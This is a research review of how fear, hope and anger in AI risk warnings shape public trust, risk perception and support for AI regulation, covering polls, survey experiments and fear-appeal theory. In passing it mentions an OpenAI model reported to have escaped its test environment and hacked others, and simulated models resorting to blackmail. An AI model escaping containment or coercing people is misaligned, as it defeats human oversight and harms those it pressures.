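# How the Emotional Tone of AI Risk Messages Affects Public Trust and Policy Support

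## What is measured: tone, trust and policy support

People who warn about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) may sound frightened, calm, hopeful or even excited. Researchers in psychology, communication and political science study how this emotional tone changes an audience's sense of the danger, its opinion of the speaker and its support for new rules.

Many of the best-known warnings about AI come from people who lead, work at or have recently left companies that build advanced AI, and the public distrusts many of them. When CNBC and Generation Lab asked 18-to-34-year-olds about nine technology leaders, at least 65% did not trust each one to act responsibly on AI, TechSpot reported. Yet *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in a *Politico* poll of more than 2,000 US adults in September 2026, about two thirds saw at least a "moderate"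 chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and only 26% attributed AI leaders' warnings to marketing.

The polls covered different age groups, and people can fear AI without having learned that fear from an executive. But much of the puzzle is explained by the difference between asking people whether they trust an executive and asking whether they think she is right.

### Tone and feeling

Emotional tone is the feeling that a message conveys or that its messenger shows. The messenger is the person or organisation the audience believes the message comes from. The audience's own feelings in response are separate from tone and often differ from it.

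Research on fear appeals (messages that try to persuade by describing a serious danger to the audience) shows how easily a message's tone can be confused with its audience's feelings. *Affect-inducing cues in risk messages* (Li, 2026) explains that "fear" in this literature conventionally refers to the threat a message depicts, not to what the audience feels. Li measured both in 228 discussion threads about a COVID-19 variant on the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu, scoring each opening post for the strength of its fear words and the 12,894 comments underneath as positive, negative or neutral. As the fear in the opening post rose, negative comments became more common up to a point, then less common. Users chose which threads to join, so the pattern could partly reflect who took part, but it still shows that counting frightening words is a poor way to measure how frightened readers are.

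The emotion a messenger shows can differ from the emotion the audience feels. Slingshot Strategies, in *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), recorded spoken answers from 1,087 US adults. One question mentioned that an AI executive had "said plainly" on television that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Nothing in the question suggested that the executive was afraid, but fear was the dominant feeling in the answers.

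### Trust in whom, and for what

Credibility is the audience's judgment that a messenger knows the facts (expertise) and reports them truthfully (trustworthiness). Audiences may rate an AI executive high on expertise but low on trustworthiness, and a single question about "trust" will not separate the two ratings.

Trust in a company is mostly about its conduct. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) measured it in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* by asking 1,099 US adults in 2023 whether they trusted AI companies, whether they trusted the makers of large language models to put safety over profits, and whether they trusted an AI's creators to control all its current and future versions. Someone can answer "no" to all three questions and still believe a warning from the head of such a company. For example, Slingshot Strategies read people a statement by Elon Musk, whose company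 makes the chatbot Grok, that AI is an existential risk, and then asked whether they trusted him to manage that risk. The warning resonated with many respondents, but a majority did not trust him to manage the risk. Several brought up, unprompted, the contradiction of warning about AI while building it.

Policy support means approval of a specific policy, which people may express in a survey or through actions such as donating. The level of support depends heavily on the policy. In the *Politico* poll, 48% agreed that AI is now advanced enough to justify an outright pause in development, while Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported 86% support for independent safety standards. Quinnipiac also found that 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival, so some people must support the standards without sharing that concern.

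Trust and policy support can move in opposite directions. In the survey by Bullock and colleagues, people who trusted government more also supported slowing AI down more, by 0.23 standard deviations for each standard deviation of trust (a standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around their average). People who trusted AI companies more supported it less, by 0.27 standard deviations, probably because those who expect companies to behave well see less need to force them to. So an executive who admits that the company's own product is dangerous could seem more honest to a listener while also lowering that listener's trust in the company and raising their support for regulation.

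The link with company trust is fragile, though. When Bullock and colleagues accounted for how risky people thought AI was, the figure for slowing AI down fell from 0.27 to 0.14, and trust in companies no longer predicted support for bans. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries and found no significant link between trust in technology firms and agreement that AI requires regulation. Their question was broader, and people can easily trust a firm and still think it needs rules. In both surveys, higher risk perception (how likely and severe a person thinks a harm is) was associated with more support for regulation.

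### How a survey experiment works

Surveys like these can show which views go together, but not what effect a message had, because people who seek out alarming messages already differ from people who avoid them. To measure that effect, researchers run survey experiments, showing different messages to randomly assigned groups and comparing their answers.

Jeon and Kim (2026), in *The Role of Fear, Hope, Message Fatigue, and Message Shocking Value*, ran a fairly typical experiment on a subject far from AI. They recruited 603 US residents online and gave everyone the same information about testing sewage for COVID-19. They then randomly assigned each person one of five further texts: a fearful or a hopeful one, each in a "we" or a "you" version, or a plain control text. Because assignment was random, the groups should differ on average only in what they read. The control group shows how people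 answer when the text doesn't try to stir a feeling.

Participants then rated four statements, such as "I'm supportive of COVID-19 monitoring in wastewater", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and Jeon and Kim averaged the ratings into one support score. The fearful texts produced more support than the hopeful ones. But the average score across all groups was 4.04 out of 5, which left little room for any message to raise it.

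Researchers also use a manipulation check to test whether a message produced the intended emotion. Jeon and Kim asked people how much fear they felt, from 1 (none) to 5 (a great deal). The fear group averaged 1.73, the hope group 1.40 and the control group 1.36, so the fear texts did raise fear, but only slightly for most readers. The hope texts produced no more hope than the control text, so the study's comparison between "fear" and "hope" has little to do with felt hope.

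Some checks of tone have participants rate the message instead of their own feelings. In *Effects of Fear and Humor Appeals in Public Service Announcements (PSAs)*, a study about buying medicines through social media, participants rated fear-based announcements as scarier than humorous ones (4.97 vs. 4.04). People can rate an announcement as scary without being scared by it.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, ran a survey experiment on AI. They collected 900 responses in the US and randomly assigned each participant to read one of five packets. Four packets explained AI systems neutrally and differed in whether the wording attributed human qualities to the systems. The fifth, labelled "Doomsday", consisted of excerpts from published articles on catastrophic risk, including a comparison of AI with nuclear weapons. Participants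 answered questions about AI before and after reading.

The human-sounding wording made little difference, but after the Doomsday packet people saw AI's effect on society less positively and had less confidence in safety testing. Hou and colleagues calculated a Bayes factor of 147,324 for the change in views of AI's effect on society, which means their data were about 147,000 times more probable if those views had changed than if they had not. This figure measures the strength of the evidence, not the size of the change.

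This is some of the most direct evidence that a single frightening text can shift views about AI, but it has weaknesses. Hou and colleagues compared the Doomsday readers' answers with the same readers' earlier answers, not with another group's. The questions on safety testing also changed between the two rounds, which could explain part of the shift in those answers, though the question about society stayed the same. The researchers excluded 85 people who did badly on a reading test, 38 of them from one packet and only three from the Doomsday packet, so the remaining groups match slightly less well than they did after random assignment. Most important here, the Doomsday packet differed from the others in its facts as well as its tone. A proper test of tone needs the same facts in different words, as in the other four packets.

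### How large is an effect?

Studies use different scales, so researchers convert their results into a common unit. The usual one is Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the pooled standard deviation:

d = (M₁ − M₀) / s, where s = √[((n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₀ − 1)s₀²) / (n₁ + n₀ − 2)]

M₁ and M₀ are the averages of the two groups, s₁ and s₀ are their standard deviations, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of people in them.

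In an invented example, 200 people read a fearful warning about AI and another 200 read a calm one with the same facts. On a seven-point scale of support for safety standards, the fearful group averages 5.0 with a standard deviation of 1.5, and the calm group averages 4.4 with a standard deviation of 1.7. The pooled standard deviation is √[(2.25 + 2.89) / 2], or about 1.60, so Cohen's d is 0.6 / 1.60, or about 0.37. If the answers follow a bell curve, the average person in the fearful group supports the standards more than about 65% of the calm group do. The psychologist Jacob Cohen suggested treating a d of 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. The estimate is fairly noisy even with 200 people per group, and the 95% confidence interval for the 0.6-point difference runs from about 0.3 to 0.9.

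Effect sizes depend on the comparison group. *The As-If Machine* (2026), a University of Michigan study, tested an AI system that helps people write stories about their own lives under different policies. The stories made risks feel closer than a vignette did, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations in two policy areas. Compared with a group that wrote about something unrelated, the differences were 0.80 and 0.90. The effects on policy attitudes differed much more between the two areas, at 0.16 for science funding and 0.54 for satellite cybersecurity when compared with the vignette.

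### Why mediation is weaker evidence

Researchers usually want to know whether a message worked and why. Mediation analysis is the standard tool for studying why. It estimates a, how much the message changed an intermediate variable such as fear, and b, how strongly that variable is associated with the outcome among people who read the same message. The product a × b is the part of the effect that seems to come through fear.

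The link between fear and policy support, b, is hard to interpret as causal because researchers randomly assign the message, not the fear. People who already worry about a problem may feel more afraid and support more policy whatever message they read, and people who favour a policy may report feelings that fit it.

In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), a climate experiment with 1,654 people, emotions were closely tied to policy support, but the messages hardly changed those emotions. A model that included five emotions explained 47% of the variation in policy support, yet the messages had no significant effect on motivation, fear, hope or guilt. One message made people slightly less relaxed about the future (a = −0.14), and more relaxed people supported policy less (b = −0.29), which gives an indirect effect of about 0.04.

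A stronger design randomises the emotion. In *Emotions and Policy Views*, Algan, Davoine and colleagues (2025) showed people a wildfire video designed either to frighten them or to make them angry. The fear video raised fear but changed none of the four climate outcomes, which included support for climate policies, while the anger video changed all four. However, the anger video also blamed an electricity company's negligence and a lenient government, and viewers may have reacted to that information. In a separate experiment with 3,800 people, Algan and colleagues dealt with this problem by using videos unrelated to the policies they asked about.

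### From message to policy view

These pieces suggest a rough causal chain. A warning may or may not arouse an emotion. If the emotion is fear, much depends on efficacy, the belief that a response would work (response efficacy) and that one can carry it out, alone (self-efficacy) or with others (collective efficacy). According to the review of the field in *How Can E-Cigarette Fear Appeals Improve the Perceived Threat*, fear-appeal theory gives this belief as much weight as the threat itself. For AI, self-efficacy is likely to be low because nobody can personally make a company's model safe in the way a smoker can quit, so belief in laws and collective action probably matters more.

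The warning can also provoke reactance, the anger and counter-arguing people show when they feel a message is meant to take away their freedom to choose. People also judge the messenger, and all these reactions together may or may not change their views on policy.

These steps can happen in a different order. Slingshot Strategies found that opinions of Grok had less to do with the product than with how people already felt about Musk, and in a case like that people judge the messenger first. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes something similar in focus groups. Warnings from Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave liberals a fairly convincing reason to worry about catastrophe, but did not convince conservatives. In a second round, Engagious replaced the executives with the story of an OpenAI model that had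 escaped its test environment and hacked others, and the message became much more persuasive. Engagious also changed other parts of the script, and participants were not randomly assigned, so the improvement could have come from the real incident, the absence of the executives or some other edit.

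## Fear and the sense of risk

Most of what researchers know about frightening messages comes from health campaigns, which describe a danger such as lung cancer and then recommend a response such as quitting smoking. Much of this research draws on the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* (1992). To explain why some fear appeals fail, she argued that people can respond to fear in two ways, depending on whether they think they can do anything about the danger.

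### The extended parallel process model

According to the model, people judge a warning in two steps. They first ask how severe the harm would be and how likely it is to happen to them. If the danger seems trivial or irrelevant, they don't go on to the second step. Witte (1995), in *Generating Effective Risk Messages*, gives the example of radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses and can cause lung cancer. In 1988 US health agencies announced that 80 million households should test for it. The tests were simple and cheap, but the public barely responded, partly because people assumed the level in their own home was below average.

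If the danger seems serious, people then ask whether the recommended response would work and whether they could carry it out. If the message doesn't help them answer, they rely on experience and prior beliefs. Someone who worries about skin cancer and trusts sunscreen will probably buy some, but someone just as worried who thinks it is too late may refuse to think about skin cancer at all. Witte calls buying the sunscreen "danger control", because it addresses the danger, and avoiding the subject "fear control", because it addresses only the fear. Fear control also includes denying the risk and deciding that the message is manipulative.

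Perceived threat therefore determines how strongly people react, and efficacy determines whether they become more or less willing to act. The most useful prediction is that people with moderate efficacy become more willing to act as the threat grows, until they reach what Witte calls the critical point, where the danger starts to seem greater than their ability to deal with it. Past that point, more alarm makes them less willing to act. People with high efficacy never reach the critical point, and people with low efficacy reach it almost immediately.

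Witte also proposed a score for predicting which reaction will dominate in a given person:

D = z(efficacy) − z(threat)

Here z is the person's standardised rating, which is their rating minus the sample average, divided by the sample's standard deviation. A positive D predicts danger control and a negative D predicts fear control.

In a hypothetical example, a group of people read a warning about AI and rate both the threat and their efficacy from 1 to 7. The threat ratings have a mean of 5.0 and a standard deviation of 1.2, and the efficacy ratings have a mean of 3.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5. Anna rates the threat 6.2 and her efficacy 2.0, which standardise to (6.2 − 5.0) / 1.2 = 1 and (2.0 − 3.5) / 1.5 = −1. Subtracting the threat score from the efficacy score gives a D of −2, so the model predicts that she will avoid the subject or dismiss the warning. Ben also rates the threat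 6.2 but rates his efficacy 5.9, which standardises to 1.6. His D is 0.6, so the model predicts that he will look for something to do.

This score can rank people within an audience, but it can't show whether a warning about AI has pushed the audience as a whole past the critical point. Standardising forces the average D in any sample to be zero, so the formula will put roughly half of almost any audience into fear control, however frightening or reassuring the message was. In Witte's two pilot studies the split was 20 to 19 and 78 to 67. If you subtract the raw ratings instead, Ben scores −0.3 and lands on the other side of the critical point.

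The pilot evidence was also thin, as Witte acknowledged. In the smaller study, 40 students read a message about preventing AIDS. Those with a positive D had significantly more favourable attitudes towards condoms, but not significantly stronger intentions to use them.

### Where AI fits in the model

Witte connected her model to the psychologist Paul Slovic's research, which found that people judge hazards mainly by how much they dread them and how unknown they seem. She suggested that dread roughly corresponds to perceived threat, and that people feel less able to deal with hazards they don't understand. Radioactive waste, nuclear reactor accidents and DNA technology scored high on both dread and unfamiliarity, so she expected them to produce a lot of fear control.

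An AI catastrophe probably belongs in the same group. It would be new and hard to observe in advance, and ordinary people would have little control over it.

Her account of the aftermath of the 1986 Chernobyl accident suggests how a warning about such a hazard can fail to address what its audience wants to know. European authorities tried to reassure people that their own countries' reactors were safe. But in a French poll near two nuclear power stations, only 11% of people wanted information about the risk of an accident, while 40% wanted to know what would protect the public if one happened, and 43% asked about preventing accidents and the effects of radioactivity. People who warn about AI could make a similar mistake if they argue only about the probability of catastrophe and don't discuss how to prevent it or protect people.

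The model's treatment of anger fits AI badly, though. Witte counts angry protest by a nuclear reactor's neighbours as fear control, alongside denial and looking away. That makes sense for smoking, because getting angry at a health agency doesn't protect a smoker's lungs. But people who get angry at an AI company and demand regulation may be doing one of the few things that could reduce the danger. So a study of AI warnings can't treat anger as a sign that a warning failed without checking what the angry people go on to support.

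### Does fear without efficacy backfire?

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), the largest meta-analysis of fear appeals, pooled 248 samples from 127 articles, with 27,372 participants in total. It compared people who saw a more frightening message with people who saw a milder one, a neutral one or none at all. On average, giving more weight to the more precise studies, the more frightening message moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the recommended direction by 0.29 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.35). This effect is fairly small but consistent in direction.

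Fear appeals had an average effect of 0.43 across 92 samples when they told people that they could act or that acting would work, and 0.21 across 154 samples when they did not. The confidence interval for the second figure runs from 0.13 to 0.29, entirely above zero, so Tannenbaum and colleagues rejected the idea that fear appeals without such a statement backfire. They found no type of message, behaviour or audience for which fear appeals did significant harm.

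Other meta-analyses are less reassuring. Witte and Mike Allen concluded in 2000 that strong fear appeals persuade people better than weak ones, but that strong fear combined with weak efficacy produces the most defensive reactions. They wrote that fear appeals "work only when accompanied by" efficacy messages. *Threatening communication* (Peters, Ruiter and Kok, 2013) included only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured behaviour. Just six studies qualified, and in those a stronger threat changed behaviour for the better only when efficacy was high.

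Much of the disagreement comes from what each team counted:

- **Low efficacy.** Tannenbaum and colleagues checked whether a message contained an efficacy statement. Someone who reads that smoking kills, with no further advice, already knows that quitting helps. In the six experiments that Peters and colleagues used, researchers deliberately varied efficacy itself.
- **Outcomes.** Tannenbaum and colleagues averaged attitudes, intentions and behaviour together, while Peters and colleagues counted only behaviour. It is easier to approve of flossing than to floss.
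- **Comparisons.** Peters and colleagues relied on random assignment within each experiment. Tannenbaum and colleagues compared different studies with each other, and they acknowledge that such comparisons are correlational, because studies with efficacy statements may differ in other ways too.

On the other hand, six experiments are very few, and one or two odd results could change the average a lot.

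Both sides are partly right about AI. Policy support in a survey is an attitude, so the broader average of Tannenbaum and colleagues is the better guide to it. But self-efficacy is likely to be low for AI, so a frightening warning that offers no remedy may have an effect smaller than 0.21. Such a warning would probably still shift opinion a little, but it would be much less reliable at getting people to act.

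The results also vary a lot around this average, and about 85% of that variation reflects real differences between studies rather than chance. The participants were 23 years old on average, and most samples were made up of students. In the 45 samples from the general population, the average effect was 0.14, and its confidence interval reached down to zero. Tannenbaum and colleagues couldn't test whether warnings from self-interested groups such as companies work less well, because most studies reported little about who sent the message.

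Their data suggest that making an already frightening message more frightening may achieve little. In the 21 samples where researchers compared at least three levels of fear, the difference between high and moderate fear was −0.05, with a confidence interval from −0.34 to 0.24. That is consistent with a ceiling on the effect of fear, although the interval is too wide to rule out a modest gain or loss. For AI, this could mean that the word "extinction" won't do much more to move someone who already finds the risk serious.

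Health researchers still disagree about whether fear appeals work. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours them, while the Drug Free Action Alliance considers them ineffective.

### Fear and anger

A warning can make people angry as well as afraid, and the two emotions change the sense of risk in opposite ways. In *Fear, Anger, and Risk* (2001), the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner found that fearful people gave pessimistic estimates of risk and preferred safe options. Angry people gave optimistic estimates and were more willing to gamble, and their estimates were closer to those of happy people than to those of fearful people. The pattern was the same in people prone to one of the emotions and in people in whom the researchers had induced it.

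They attributed the difference to how each emotion makes a situation look. Fear comes with a sense that events are uncertain and outside anyone's control, while anger comes with a sense that what happened is clear and that a person is responsible. These impressions carry over into unrelated judgments, so an angry person sees the future as more predictable and controllable, and therefore less risky.

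Anger about AI could therefore lower risk perception and still raise policy support. A reader who learns that a company ignored its own safety tests may see the problem as a reckless company that regulators could restrain, and feel less dread about AI in general. In the wildfire experiment by Algan and colleagues, only the anger video changed climate views, which fits this account, though that video also gave viewers someone to blame. Lerner and Keltner didn't study AI or regulation, so the link to policy support is an inference.

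### Experiments with AI warnings

Three sets of experiments have tested how warnings affect people's sense of the risks of AI. In all three, the frightening texts differed from the others in their facts as well as their tone, and none compared a warning that offered a remedy with one that didn't. So although the experiments are good evidence about the effect of warnings, they are weak evidence about the effect of tone or of offering a remedy.

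In May 2024, researchers gave US adults mock news articles of about 400 words. The sample of 3,165 people matched the census on age, gender, education, region and race. One article described how AI could improve health care, jobs, public safety and education, and the other described what could go wrong in the same areas. A control group read only a one-sentence definition of AI.

On seven-point scales, the article about risks lowered people's expectations of AI's effects on daily life by 0.80 points, or 13% of the scale's range. It lowered support for developing AI by 0.67 points and raised support for federal regulation by 0.21. The article about benefits had weaker effects, raising expectations by 0.40 points and support for development by 0.24. It did not significantly change support for regulation.

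These effects are large for a single article, but the experiment has a flaw that could have inflated them. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on the article page. The control group had no article, so this removed impatient readers only from the two groups that read one. Those groups ended up with 829 and 877 people, compared with 1,330 in the control group, and the three groups may no longer have been alike.

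Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested warnings about catastrophe in particular. They ran three experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about either catastrophic risks, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or benefits. A control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the sets would differ in content but not style.

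The catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 in June, which is 6% to 7% of the scale. In June, Hoes and Gilardi also asked the question on a ten-point scale. Ratings there rose by 0.31 points, about 3% of the scale, and the rise was not significant after they corrected for the number of tests. The effect on risk perception is probably real, but its size depends on how the question is asked. Because the control group read nothing, part of the effect may come from simply being reminded of AI.

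The Doomsday readers in the experiment by Hou and colleagues had much more to read, seven or eight pages. Their packet combined a paper on catastrophic risks from the Center for AI Safety, a *New York Times* article about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and Anthropic's research on models that resorted to blackmail in simulations. Two of the three texts therefore contained warnings from AI insiders, but Hou and colleagues didn't test whether that made a difference.

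On five-point scales, the 97 Doomsday readers' rating of AI's effect on society fell by 0.40 points, and their confidence in safety testing fell by 0.32. Among people who read the four neutral packets, the same ratings rose by about 0.10 and 0.18 on average. Relative to the neutral packets, the Doomsday packet therefore lowered both ratings by about half a point. Hou and colleagues did not report this comparison, but it rules out the rewording of the safety questions as an explanation for the gap, because all the groups answered the same reworded questions in the second round.

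Agreement that humans might lose control of AI fell by 0.14 points among Doomsday readers, even though they had read seven pages of warnings. But the second round used more extreme statements, such as that humans may no longer be able to turn advanced AI off, and agreement fell further in the other groups, by 0.29 to 0.75 points. The packet may have kept concern higher than it would otherwise have been, though Hou and colleagues' own test of the Doomsday readers' answers was inconclusive.

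### Does talk of catastrophe crowd out present harms?

Many critics worry that warnings about extinction distract from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and misinformation. The editors of *Nature* made this case in 2023, and *Big bang, low bar* quotes their view that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". If this is true of individual readers, catastrophe headlines should lower their ratings of present harms.

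To test this directly, Hoes and Gilardi asked participants how capable AI is of causing present harms, how likely those harms are in the next ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows how the catastrophe headlines changed the answers. They had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, three or four would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect, so the table gives their p-values adjusted for the number of tests.

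| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | June | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

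Six of the seven changes are increases, including the only clearly significant one. The seventh is a drop of 0.42 in perceived impact in May, which just missed significance. This drop is the best evidence in the data for the critics, but it did not reappear in June, when the sample was larger. Based on the unadjusted p-values, the June results are hard to reconcile with a drop of more than about 0.2 points on any of the ten-point scales.

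People also rated AI as more capable of causing present harms than catastrophic ones, and thought present harms were more likely, even after reading the catastrophe headlines. Readers of the Doomsday packet were likewise no more or less likely afterwards to expect AI to replace human workers.

In ratings like these, people can worry about everything at once, but newspapers have limited space and legislatures have limited time. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes makes the fairly modest claim that talking about distant dangers does not necessarily make people less alert to current ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open whether talk of catastrophe affects funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

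According to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), attention to immediate AI concerns has not decreased as discussion of existential risk has grown, and in some cases it has increased. This is evidence against critics who say that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, but it is not decisive. Interest in every aspect of AI has grown, and present harms might have received even more attention if people had talked less about extinction.

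## Hope and the belief that action can work

A warning about AI can worry people without telling them what would help. Hopeful messages address this by describing ways out of the danger. Very few researchers have tested such messages about AI, so most of the evidence comes from studies of climate change, another danger that one person can do little about.

### Efficacy when nobody can fix the problem alone

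Ordinary people can influence AI risk only through the companies that build AI and the governments that regulate those companies. Response efficacy for AI is therefore mostly a belief about policy, for example that mandatory testing would catch a dangerous model before its release. Collective efficacy is the belief that enough people acting together could get such a rule passed and enforced. Self-efficacy is limited to smaller things, such as knowing how to write to a legislator and having the time.

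Feldman and Hart (2015), in *Using Political Efficacy Messages to Increase Climate Activism*, distinguish internal efficacy, the feeling that one can easily take part in politics, from external efficacy, the belief that officials will respond. They wrote news articles about a real proposal by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to cut carbon pollution from power plants, changing the headline and one paragraph so that each version stressed a different kind of efficacy. The table summarises those paragraphs and adds invented equivalents for an AI rule.

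| Kind of efficacy | Paragraph about the EPA proposal | Invented equivalent for AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internal | Many Americans find it easy to send the EPA a comment | Commenting on the draft safety rule takes ten minutes |
| External | The EPA has a strong record of responding to comments and may change the rule | The regulator rewrote its last draft after public comments |
| Response | The rule can slow warming and sea-level rise, and China and India may follow | Testing would catch dangerous models, and other countries may adopt it |

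Supporting a law requires less belief that action can work than campaigning for one does, because people can tell a pollster they want a law even if they doubt it will ever pass. In *UK Compass*, a survey of 2,911 UK adults in December 2025, 85% wanted stronger laws to make AI safe, although 80% distrusted the government's ability to control AI. Doubt that action can work therefore doesn't stop people from wanting rules, but it could still discourage them from campaigning.

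A message can also build belief in the wrong kind of action. Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, note that the oil company British Petroleum developed the idea of measuring a personal carbon footprint. Major environmental agencies now promote it, but there is little evidence that it works, and a heavy focus on it may make policy changes seem less urgent. An AI campaign that told people to protect themselves by using chatbots less could have the same problem.

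Sinclair and colleagues measured collective efficacy by asking how much an action would help the environment if many people took it. A similar question would suit surveys about AI, because people who know that one letter to a legislator will almost certainly change nothing may still think that 100,000 letters would make a difference.

### An early test of fear and hope about AI

For her master's dissertation at the University of Oxford, Johanna Roniger ran one of the few experiments comparing fear and hope in warnings about AI. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to read one of three articles she had written.

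All three articles explained that AI was advancing rapidly and that future systems might cause a catastrophe if someone misused them or they got out of control. The fear article covered only these risks. The hope article highlighted promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed article moved from fear to hope. Participants then reported what they had felt while reading and answered questions about the risks, two policies and their own plans.

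The fear article raised risk perception the most, followed by the mixed article and then the hope article. On a scale from 1 (extremely low risk) to 7 (extremely high), 9% of the fear group gave the top score, compared with 2% of the control group, or about 27 people compared with 6 if the four groups were equal in size. The share who gave the lowest score was a third of that in the control group. Most of the increase in risk perception seemed to come from the fear readers felt, but they also found the fear article less credible, which weakened its effect.

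Roniger then asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI, much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. All three articles raised support significantly above the control group's. The hope group had the highest average, but the differences between the three articles were not significant.

The hope article did no worse than the fear article here, even though people who felt more fear also supported the regulator more. Readers of the hope article had more faith that regulation would be effective and found the article more credible, which apparently made up for its weaker effect on fear. Feeling hopeful doesn't seem to have mattered much in itself. These results fit the extended parallel process model, in which people need to believe in a remedy as well as feel threatened.

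Fear was the emotion most strongly associated with support for the other policy, a six-month pause on some AI development. Hopeful participants were less likely to support the pause, while women and older people were more likely to.

A probable explanation is that support for each policy depends on whether people think efforts to make AI safe are working. A regulator is one of those efforts, so people have more reason to support it if they learn that such efforts are promising. A pause makes most sense to people who think those efforts are failing. If this is right, adding reassuring news about safety work to a warning may increase support for a regulator but risks weakening support for a pause.

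Readers of the fear and hope articles were also more likely than the control group to say they would look for information about AI risks or start a conversation about them in the next six months. These effects were fairly small, and both kinds of emotion contributed to them.

The study has serious limits, and Roniger asked readers to interpret it with caution. She wrote that she had tested too many things without robust hypotheses and had struggled to choose the right statistical analysis. Each emotion also had only one article, so any other feature of that article could have produced the result. The hope article, for example, described safety efforts that the fear article left out. Her explanations of why each article worked rest on mediation analysis, which is weaker evidence than the differences between the groups.

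The study was also too small to show that hope and fear work equally well. With about 300 people per group, a comparison of two articles has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.23 standard deviations and would often miss a smaller one. The hope article could therefore have been modestly more or less effective than the fear article on regulation.

Roniger modelled her policy questions on polls from 2023, and Americans have heard far more about AI since then. Larger experiments have supported parts of her results. Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about catastrophe raised some ratings of the risk, and in another experiment from 2024, a mock news article about AI's dangers raised support for federal regulation. But neither experiment included an article about remedies, so her comparison of fear with hope still needs replication.

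### When good news lowers support

Climate campaigners disagree about hope too. The activist Greta Thunberg told the World Economic Forum in 2019 that she wanted her audience to panic rather than hope. *Can you picture it* (2025) describes the same split among researchers. Some warn that frightening messages make climate change seem insurmountable and leave people feeling helpless, while others worry that people become complacent without a sense of threat.

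In *A cautionary note about messages of hope*, Hornsey and Fielding (2016) tested whether good news about carbon emissions would motivate people to do more. Emissions had stopped growing in 2014 for the first time in 40 years. In the main experiment, 431 participants read an optimistic, pessimistic or neutral message about progress in cutting emissions.

The optimistic message made people feel less at risk and less distressed than the pessimistic one did, and so motivated them less to act. It also did not raise efficacy, which was supposed to be the main advantage of hope. Hornsey and Fielding concluded that the fear of complacency was justified.

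But their optimistic message was about progress already made. It suggested that the problem was getting smaller and gave readers no new measure to support. The AI equivalent would be an announcement that companies are making good progress on safety.

Good news about AI can have a similar effect on policy support. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, showed 2,142 Americans positive or negative messages about AI's effect on the environment. The positive messages made people more optimistic, lowered their support for regulation and raised their support for subsidies to help people adopt AI. But in the 2024 experiment with mock news articles, the article about AI's benefits did not significantly change support for regulation.

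Some climate researchers therefore distinguish constructive hope from false hope, such as wishful thinking. In surveys, people with constructive hope are more likely to act politically and to support limits on emissions, and people with false hope are less likely to. Similarly, constructive doubt is associated with more engagement, and fatalistic doubt, the belief that humans can do nothing, with less. These are correlations, so engaged people may simply have more reason for constructive hope. The findings still suggest that a warning should draw attention to efforts under way more than to progress already made, as Roniger's hope article mostly did.

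Hopeful messages also have to be believable. When Engagious tested an optimistic script about AI in its focus groups, participants didn't believe many of the claims about health, food production and the economy, or that AI would solve the problem of its own energy use. Pleasant feelings alone may not do much. In the research that used the wildfire videos, videos that induced positive emotions had little effect on policy views.

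### Climate messages that offer a remedy

*Communicating hope about societal issues*, a dissertation on climate messages, recommends that hopeful messages build self-, collective and response efficacy and give reasons to expect that people will try to solve the problem and succeed. It also recommends making sure that the audience already thinks the problem is important. According to the dissertation, American news coverage has emphasised the harms of warming more than the solutions.

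The EPA experiment by Feldman and Hart tested some of this advice on 425 US adults in June 2014. The three efficacy groups read about the proposal, while the control group read only a short paragraph on the damage climate change would do. On a seven-point scale, hope averaged 3.23 in the control group, 3.81 after the internal efficacy message, 3.99 after the external one and 4.24 after the response one. The gap between the response and control groups is about 0.6 standard deviations, which is fairly large for a single paragraph and headline. Some of that gap may come from hearing about the proposal at all, because the control group never learned that a plan existed.

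More hope did not lead to more action, however. Feldman and Hart asked people how likely they were to contact officials, protest, sign a petition, volunteer or donate, and whether they wanted a link to the EPA's comment page. About 21% wanted the link. None of the messages significantly changed the answers to either question.

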